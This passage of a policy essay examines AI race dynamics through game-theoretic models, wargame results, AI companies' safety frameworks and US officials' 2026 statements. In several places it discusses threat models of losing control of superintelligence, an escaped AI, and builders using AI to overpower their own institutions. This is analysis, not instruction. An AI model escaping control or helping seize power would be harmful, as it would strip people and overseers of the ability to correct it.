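Stafford and colleagues also find that the most dangerous competitor may be one that is somewhat behind. They compare it to a runner who can win only by cheating. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has less need to cheat. In their model, a capable laggard cuts corners if it is hostile enough, and the leader may then take more risks too. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models one remedy, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

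### A trap for the confident?

According to Katzke and Futerman, advocates of an American race to superintelligence must assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. These advocates must also assume that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be extremely dangerous.

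If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The AI would also have to improve very quickly to give anyone a decisive advantage before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. If the builders did control it, they could use it to overpower their own country's institutions as well as its enemies.

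Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma. Each country prefers to cooperate if the other does, and to race if the other races. Their matrix gives a country these payoffs:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country cooperates | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

(The printed matrix fits their description only if the first number in each pair belongs to the column player. In the usual order, cooperation would be best whatever the rival did.)

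With these numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine. That supports their claim that inspections can be far from perfect. But the result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing against a rival that holds back. If that payoff were 9, the chance of cooperation would have to be at least even. If it were 11, the country would race however much it trusted its rival. The risk of losing control affects this payoff, so it helps determine which of these games the two countries are playing.

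Katzke and Futerman come close to testing this. In one example, the United States is 90% sure that it can control a superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States goes ahead because its 10% risk of losing control is lower than 20%. An agreement with inspections could change the decision if it brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or below 1% if the United States were 99% sure of keeping control.

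Confidence in alignment doesn't remove the other two dangers. A rival would still have reason to attack, and a superintelligence that obeys a few officials would enable them to take over their own country. Katzke and Futerman also give a good reason to doubt that a country could win the race without a war. The project would be too large to hide, and a rival that knew about it would probably leave it alone only if it thought it could win the race itself. The race would then be close, with no time to spare for safety. Someone confident in alignment can reject their argument about loss of control, but still needs a reason to think that a rival would let them build up a lead.

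### When does a moratorium serve a state's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that can each race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, but there is no risk if a pausing state wins. The model keeps the 15% fixed and varies the harm from a catastrophe, C, measured against the value of a safe win. Both states face the same risk and the same harm, so the model leaves out disagreement about either.

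Suppose neither state is ahead, the loser gets nothing, and capability decides the race fairly reliably. Under the formulas in the paper's appendix, both states race if C is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9, whatever each expects the other to do. Between those values, each pauses only if it expects the other to, which is the trust dilemma again.

Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes restraint easier. If that uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is less likely to win. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers both thresholds.

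A large lead creates a different problem. Suppose the frontrunner would beat the laggard 88% of the time if both raced or both paused, and C is 3. The frontrunner does best by pausing, but the laggard does best by racing, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Because the frontrunner's pause gives the laggard this better chance, the frontrunner's fear of catastrophe isn't enough to produce a moratorium.

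In this model, even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. Pausing is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a ban. The model also assumes that alignment is certain to succeed if people take their time, so its payoffs are less credible to anyone who doubts this.

The first threshold also depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If that risk is only 3% and racing is as much of a shortcut as before, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 12. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger of losing control has been rising since 2023, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, and that this brings a moratorium closer. Growing confidence in alignment would have the opposite effect.

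### When can rival firms slow down together?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit could agree on pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at some fraction of full speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits. The hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, and may rise. Both firms know the hazard rate, so they can't disagree about it.

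Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, profits grow by roughly 10% a year. If both stay level with safety research, they grow by roughly 5%. Racing together is therefore worth about five percentage points of growth a year. In the simplest version of the model, where the hazard is the same however far the leader has gone beyond safety research, the results are:

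| Chance of disaster per year beyond the safe level | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

The upper threshold is 10% because a leader whose rival always races gives up about ten points of its own growth by slowing to the safe speed. Between the two thresholds, both firms may prefer to pace but still race, because neither gains by slowing down if the other won't. Firms that think the danger is below the lower threshold can't slow down together, even if the rest of the world would like them to. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they also cared about the harm to others.

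Faster safety research makes firms more willing to pace here, which seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues. If safety research moved at 80% of full speed, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, because firms that stayed safe would grow almost as fast as firms that raced. But research that made it less dangerous to go beyond the safe level would lower the hazard rate, which would make firms more willing to race.

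Fudenberg and Koh also look at secrecy. Firms often use models internally before releasing them, so a firm could speed up without its rival noticing until later. In the example above, with profits discounted at 15% a year, pacing survives a delay in detection of nearly five years if the annual hazard is 7%, but only about one year if it is 5.5%. Firms that think racing is less dangerous therefore have to watch each other more closely to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside the firms and report on their progress.

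More information is good in Fudenberg and Koh's model but often bad in the one by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Fear of that response helps keep both firms slow.

### What people do in simulated races

Real people may not behave like the players in a model. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, think tanks, universities and other groups. At least 39 sessions included someone with expert knowledge.

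In the games, the companies generally raced. They stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it in their own research. In quite a few games, the side behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. A few games produced agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly, but teams often broke them.

In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly gave the team about to deploy its most advanced AI a chance to wait. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, although many players already knew about the risks. Some players agreed to pause earlier in the game, and the facilitators thought those games often went better.

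The rules may explain part of this result. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when they had no later turn in which to benefit from waiting. A dice roll usually settled whether the AI was safe, so the games can't show how a real developer would react to worrying test results. The players' companies and lives also didn't depend on the outcome.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and wrote up their impressions. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They report that players acting as China took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so this result shows how such people imagine China's leaders. The games are more useful for revealing moves that the simpler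 models leave out, such as stealing a rival's AI, than for estimating how often anyone would make them.

### Which models vary belief in solvability?

Armstrong and colleagues, and later Emery-Xu and colleagues, don't vary the belief that alignment is solvable. In their models, precautions reduce the risk by a known amount, and everyone knows that full precautions remove it. Roussel and colleagues hold the risk from racing at 15% and vary only how bad a catastrophe would be. They leave differing beliefs about how bad it would be to future work, but mention a 2026 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that includes beliefs about costs and about when AGI will arrive. In one example, Katzke and Futerman give the United States a 90% belief that alignment is solvable, but they don't vary it.

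Stafford and colleagues vary how safe the technology is, and Fudenberg and Koh vary the hazard rate. These variations come closest to varying confidence in alignment, but the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always share an estimate. David Tan's model of benevolent preemption lets rivals differ in how safely they can build AI.

Disagreement about the hazard would make pacing harder. Suppose one of Fudenberg and Koh's firms thought the annual hazard was 3% and the other thought it was 12%, with the thresholds still at 5% and 10%. The confident firm would expect to do better by racing, whatever the other did, so they could not pace together for long. If the two started level, the worried firm would gain nothing by slowing alone, because the hazard depends only on the firm in front.

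## How have AI companies argued for being first?

OpenAI began with part of the safe-first argument. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. He, Musk and several others founded OpenAI later that year.

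Altman openly stated one premise, that AI is coming whoever builds it. His reason for being first was about who would own the AI, so it would hold even if Google were just as careful. He didn't claim that his engineers would be better than Google's at controlling a powerful AI.

### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The promise would typically take effect once the project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

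Few companies have followed the safe-first argument this far. If the point of being first is to keep AI out of careless hands, a careful developer gains nothing by racing another careful one. Dropping out may even make the race safer, because races with fewer teams are usually safer in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But the promise let OpenAI decide which projects shared its values and took safety seriously, and a company that wanted to keep racing could always decide that its rival didn't qualify.

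OpenAI also wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. Jack Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, made a similar argument about countries. He told Congress that the right policies would let the United States lead the development of AI, and that leading would let it coordinate the global response. This is a milder version of the premise that whoever builds AI first can protect everyone else.

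In April 2026 Altman published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides OpenAI. It does not mention stepping aside for another project, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious alignment problems before it goes further. This would require less of OpenAI than the old promise to step aside, but it could apply in more situations, including when OpenAI is ahead or when its rivals are careless.

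Altman now also distrusts the idea of a single winner. In a blog post that Desmarais quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. In *Our principles* he adds that no laboratory can ensure a good future alone. But sharing powerful AI widely makes it harder to stop a careless user, so the world would need defences that work while many people have it. Altman's examples are countermeasures that work against any pathogen and AI that finds and fixes weaknesses in software. These would help against misuse but would do little to restrain a superintelligence that had already escaped.

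### Why safety researchers wanted the largest models

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that people worried about AI should build it, because some dangers may appear only in very capable systems and researchers without such systems couldn't study them. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published the same year, Sam Altman similarly called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately. He wrote that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

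This is an argument for being near the front, since a laboratory six months behind the leader can study nearly the same dangers. Outside researchers could study them too if the leader gave them access. The argument supports being first only if the most important discoveries require the most advanced model.

In 2023 Anthropic left open whether alignment was solvable. It described an optimistic case, in which existing methods would largely work; an intermediate case, which would take a great deal of research; and a pessimistic case, in which nobody could make advanced AI safe. In the pessimistic case, it wrote, its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. Building large models was therefore partly a way to find out whether anyone should build larger ones. But building them also speeds up the race, and a company with billions of dollars invested in them may be slow to accept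 evidence that advanced AI can't be made safe.

### Aschenbrenner's two arguments

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2024, advised people who want to win to spend far more on alignment. He expected the public to become so alarmed as AGI approached that nobody would let a company deploy a system with, say, a 10% chance of destroying humanity. A company that could show its system was safe could deploy it while the others waited. Even if this obstacle had only a 50% chance of arising, he wrote, alignment would be extremely valuable commercially.

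Aschenbrenner believed that alignment was solvable but that nobody was on track to solve it. Current methods depend on people noticing bad behaviour, which they can't reliably do in 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand. He thought the laboratories essentially planned to improvise near the end. That might work, but the evidence would probably stay ambiguous until very late, and the ambiguity could be enough to keep a product off the market.

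This argument gives even a careless company a selfish reason to work on alignment, so it doesn't require one developer to be more careful than another. But the reward goes to whoever persuades people that their AI is safe, and a company that persuades them benefits just as much if it is wrong. A company can also use a powerful system internally without asking the public, and a government that doesn't answer to voters may not need to ask at all. Aschenbrenner himself noted in a footnote that companies may keep alignment methods secret if those methods become a competitive advantage.

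Aschenbrenner's prediction that safety would delay deployment has partly come true. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But Anthropic chose to pause, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the pressure to come mainly from outside.

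In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China because superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also argued that a comfortable lead would give the Americans time to work on alignment at the most dangerous moment. He still described alignment as unsolved but solvable.

Aschenbrenner's 2024 version contains nearly the whole safe-first argument, while his 2023 version relies on much less of it. If the public would block unsafe AI, a reckless American company couldn't beat a careful one for long, so the careful one would have less need for a lead. The case for a lead is therefore strongest against rivals that public opinion can't restrain. Aschenbrenner had China in mind in both versions, and in 2023 he thought it was a few years behind.

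### The entente strategy

Amodei made a similar case for an alliance of countries in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he set out the entente strategy that Tegmark criticized. Democracies would secure the supply of chips, build up their AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of its benefits to countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would have less to gain from competing.

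The strategy assumes that democracies can control the AI their power would depend on. This is a reasonable assumption in Amodei's essay, which he wrote to describe how things could go well, but not in a case for speed, because building up AI quickly may cause democracies to lose control of it.

He argued for more of the premises in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for building it is so simple. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop without some means of enforcement. He saw room for only a slight slowdown, in which the democracies could deny their adversaries chips and use the time gained to build more carefully.

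Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei on why he cares so much about who builds powerful AI first: "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He fears an AI that obeys the wrong people, which could happen even if China were careful about safety. In the same essay, Amodei named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments, since they control the data centres and the best models, and have daily contact with millions of users. He admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. This danger is also a problem for the safe-first argument, which asks the public to trust one of those companies with a technology that could be used to dominate everyone.

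In May 2026, Anthropic said it hoped that democracies could secure a "commanding lead" by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei had earlier made a similar argument to ChinaTalk, saying that restricting China's access to chips and worrying about races "aren't really opposed".

In June he returned to the idea of the alliance in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that a country even three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. Members of his coalition would share chips freely, deny them to adversaries, defend one another and refuse to use AI for repression at home. They would also coordinate their rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

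This plan deals with alignment much more directly than the entente strategy did. Amodei wanted independent experts to test the most powerful models for loss of control, among other dangers, and governments to be able to block any that posed an unacceptable risk. He also warned that AI might soon need stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear materials than to those for aircraft. But a failed test would delay the coalition while its adversaries kept working. The coalition would therefore need a long enough lead to stay ahead despite some failures, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

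### What companies may do if their rivals are careless

Companies also consider rivals in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out when they will hold a model back. Anthropic's framework used to commit the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, in the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It now separates the measures it plans to take whatever others do from stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, and it won't commit to the stricter ones alone. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

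Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused to add safeguards while others carried on without any, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

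Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. If one developer pauses and the others' risks stay the same, that chance falls to about 19%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it leads the other four to take more risk, raising each one's chance above about 6.2%.

If the developer who stops was the careful one, with only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk starts at about 20%, and the pause increases it if each rival's chance rises above about 5.5%. Anthropic's argument is therefore stronger if it is safer than its rivals. But the argument also requires that its departure make them more dangerous, and it might make them less dangerous by giving them one less competitor to fear.

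The argument also works better for misuse than for loss of control. If one company releases a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little danger, because a terrorist can already use the first. But each additional superintelligence that might escape adds a new chance of disaster, however many already exist. A careless rival can therefore make a company's safeguards against misuse nearly pointless without making the company's own alignment work any less necessary.

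Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or a similarly dramatic acceleration in AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

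Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. They also don't cover a close race between two careful companies that can't verify each other's safety work. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in these cases.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a narrower exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards against a particular danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. The main differences are:

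| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| When rivals' conduct matters | Before or after a rival does anything, since it makes no promise to meet the industry-wide standard alone | After a rival has built or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Limits | Delays if it is clearly ahead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk |
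| What it must disclose | How its models and safeguards compare with those of rivals, and how this affected its decision | That it has lowered its safeguards, with information showing that they are still stronger than the rival's |
| Extra approval | The board and an independent trust, if the comparison played a major part in the decision | None specific to this exception |

OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than the other developer would prevent a downward spiral in safety standards if every company adopted it, because two companies can't each be safer than the other. But one developer with no standards could still lead all the others to lower theirs to just above its level. The condition on overall risk should stop that in theory, but several companies could each make a change that seemed too small to matter, and together the changes might increase risk substantially.

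OpenAI's wording may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the critical level of hacking ability. New monitoring alone was adding about 20% to OpenAI's computing costs, which gives some idea of how large a safety tax can be. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, said that Astra had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still linking to its April 2025 announcement of the framework.

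Anthropic will no longer promise to hold back a potentially unsafe model "if someone else did it first", according to Mowshowitz's summary of the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An Anthropic employee responded to the likely criticism in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that earlier versions had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that readers could easily think the commitments were unconditional. If so, the February change removed less real protection than it seemed to, and the earlier promise was weaker than many people had thought.

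### The Race to the Top

Amodei explains Anthropic's reasoning most carefully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November 2026 essay in which he rejects the safe-first label. He says Anthropic's purpose is to make the whole industry less risky than it would be if the company didn't exist. He argues that other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, that its analyses of risk help the public oversee AI, and that good practices attract good employees, which puts pressure on competitors to match them.

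He gives an example from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's framework offers some independent evidence of copying, since OpenAI says in a footnote that two kinds of report it has adopted parallel those in Anthropic's policy.

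Companies can also follow each other in weakening safety commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But GovAI's researchers worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI can't have copied its exception from Anthropic's February policy, since it published the exception ten months earlier.

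Amodei concedes that although a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In the example of the five developers, a careful company with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe reduces the total risk only if its influence lowers each of its four rivals' chances from about 5.5% to below 5%. If its presence also makes them hurry, its good example has to offset the risk added by that hurry as well.

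Mowshowitz thinks the harms of Anthropic's strategy outweigh its benefits. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run its Race to the Top, which encourages its rivals to join both races. He considers even Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, which would make that a poor trade. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place. Amodei says in a footnote that the effect is weaker there. But if a company in second place keeps most of its influence and does much less to speed up the race, it should not try to lead.

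### Who must not be first?

Amodei gives three reasons in the November essay for not stopping: democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The first reason seems to conflict with his denial that Anthropic is racing. If somebody is going to build advanced AI and authoritarian states must not be first, a democracy has to build it before they do.

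He can avoid the contradiction by distinguishing companies from countries. He may want Anthropic to influence other American companies without having to beat them, and also want the United States to stay ahead of China. But that still leaves a race between countries. An American lead depends partly on Anthropic, so each advance it makes affects both its competition with other American companies and the country's competition with China.

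The sentence about authoritarian states, like his September remark about China, doesn't make clear whether he fears they would lose control of their AI or use it for repression. His January and June essays focus mostly on repression, but the safe-first argument is based on the fear of losing control.

According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also argues in the essay that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. In January, he thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable. By September, he was calling for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Because his view of what is possible changed in eight months, the premise that AI will advance at full speed whatever anyone does looks more like a political forecast than a fixed fact.

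### What would make Anthropic stop?

The third reason, that people can build AI safely, supports the other two. Mowshowitz says Amodei needs this belief but barely argues for it. Mowshowitz describes it as the belief that skilled operation and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones.

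Amodei lists precautions that developers can take and rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy, because the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it does this only some of the time. Even a perfect record would show only that Anthropic was willing to make sacrifices for safety. It would be weak evidence of whether the company could control a superintelligence, because the record comes from work with systems that people could still correct.

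Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This sets a low bar for continuing because, as he words it, Anthropic only has to believe that alignment is solvable in principle, the weakest of the four things people mean by "solvable". Anthropic could decide that it had too little time to solve alignment before superintelligence arrived and still believe that building AI safely was possible. The promise to stop would then not apply, although continuing would be just as dangerous as if alignment were impossible.

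The laws Amodei proposes would do more to prevent this than his promise to stop. They would limit how fast AI can improve itself and pace the most advanced models, and he says Anthropic has begun to follow such rules voluntarily. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had already delayed some of its training.

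## Do government leaders reason this way?

The laws Amodei proposes would need a government willing to pass them. In September 2026, the Trump administration flatly rejected the AI industry's calls to slow down, citing the race with China, according to Curi and Caputo's *Scoop* (2026). The administration may accept the safe-first argument, but a government can refuse to slow down without having any view on alignment.

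Most official statements about AI follow one of four lines of reasoning, each with its own assumption about alignment:

| Reasoning | What it assumes about alignment |
|---|---|
| The danger is exaggerated, so race | Alignment is not a serious problem |
| A Chinese AI that obeys China is the main danger, so race | Whoever builds advanced AI will be able to control it |
| AI is dangerous but we can build it safely, so race | We can control it, and our rival is less likely to |
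| The danger is shared, so cooperate | Nothing definite, since a small risk of a terrible loss can be enough |

Only a leader who argues that "we can build it safely" makes the safe-first argument. Someone who fears a Chinese AI that obeys its makers also assumes that AI can be controlled, but usually doesn't treat this as an open question.

American officials who talk about "super intelligence" or "SI" mean AI of any kind, because Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", ordered the federal government on September 29 to write "Super Intelligence" instead (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The phrase is therefore no evidence that these officials expect machines far better than the best humans. The White House announced that China had agreed to use the term too (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue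 amid AI tensions*). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the Chinese State Council's account of the same agreement, which uses "AI" throughout.

### Trump and Vance

On September 13, Trump repeated his slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" to reporters on his plane. He also told them he wouldn't downplay people's concerns, and predicted "more good than bad" from AI. The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports all these remarks.

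The slogan assumes that the winner will control its AI, because a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. The posts come closer to saying that the danger is exaggerated. Trump does acknowledge some danger, though. At a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to be careful", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit*.

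His remark about a smart president expresses confidence in himself. He wrote on September 24 that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. He also boasted of having stopped AI "people" such as Amodei from doing bad things. Prosecutors can frighten a company into being more careful, which may help, but they can't deter a superintelligence that has already escaped. A company that wants to obey the law may also not know how to control what it has built.

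Vice President JD Vance was more guarded. On September 14 he said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it "smartly". But he found it odd that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He also said Americans shouldn't be scared of anything (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

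These remarks don't fit any of the four lines of reasoning. Vance accepts that there are risks but doubts the motives of the people warning about them. He may suspect them of wanting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. That would be a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but a company can have selfish reasons for asking for regulation and still be right about the danger.

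Vance had been clearer in 2025. Sunil recalls that in Paris he compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sword and said that both were weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands". A sword has no goals of its own, so the comparison leaves out the risk of losing control of AI. Later that year, New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be enslaved to AI under Chinese influence.

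Douthat asked about an AI that nobody controls, and Vance answered that he feared one controlled by China. But he didn't reject a pause outright. He objected that the other side might carry on, which is when holding back is least attractive. If he meant it, reliable inspections should change his answer more than any progress in alignment would.

### Bessent's two messages

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, leads the administration's AI talks with China. In June he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", a risk he put above safety and job losses, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September he went further at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins, and that if China pulled away from the United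 States in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*).

About a week later he told Curi and Caputo that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" with China. After meeting the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend, he said he wanted a shared vision of "common goals and common threats", according to *US & China Just Agreed On Something* (2026) in the newsletter Prompt Guy.

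Bessent's two messages are compatible, although he seems to have changed sides within two weeks. Taken literally, "no day after tomorrow" means that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. The earlier calculation showed that a leader who believes this should race against a determined rival if there is any chance of winning and keeping control, but has no extra reason to race against a rival that would hold back.

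Someone who dreads a Chinese victory therefore has a strong reason to find out whether China would agree to stop. Bessent's warning is also almost no evidence of whether he thinks alignment will work, since people with opposite views on that could give the same warning.

In June he gave another reason for racing, saying that the Chinese were willing to talk about AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". On this view a lead helps in bargaining, much as Jack Clark argued in 2018 that leadership would let the United States coordinate the world's response. The argument combines racing with cooperation, so it fits more than one row of the table. Its weakness is the lack of any standard for when the lead is large enough to stop. A country that wants to negotiate from strength will always prefer to wait a little longer, and its rival may prefer to catch up before talking.

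Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation for the talks. According to Asia Times, state media said in July that Washington had asked for them after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each side treats the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, then either side risks looking weak by proposing restraint first.

Bessent came closest to the safe-first argument in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. This resembles the premise that whoever is ahead can protect everyone from careless developers. But Bessent was talking about misuse, since a model that carries out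 a cyberattack for its user is under that user's control. He didn't say that American companies could keep a superintelligence under control or that Chinese companies couldn't.

Trump, Vance and Bessent all talk about winning, but none of them expresses confidence in alignment in these remarks. Amodei, by contrast, says both that AI might escape human control and that careful developers can prevent it. An official who thinks of AI as a powerful tool wouldn't expect it to resist control, and so has little reason to mention alignment. The officials may be assuming that alignment is solvable without ever having considered the question.

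### The White House Accord

On September 29, after a series of incidents involving American companies' AI systems, Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Basu reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* also lists internal monitoring.

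Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The Accord also mentions future laws or regulations but doesn't specify them.

Someone who accepts the safe-first argument could welcome this because, if outside evaluators find dangerous behaviour that a company has missed, American AI becomes safer and the United States loses very little time. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could welcome it just as much, because a voluntary page is much less burdensome than a law. Reactions that day divided along these lines. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the matter as settled. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that it was only "a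 start".

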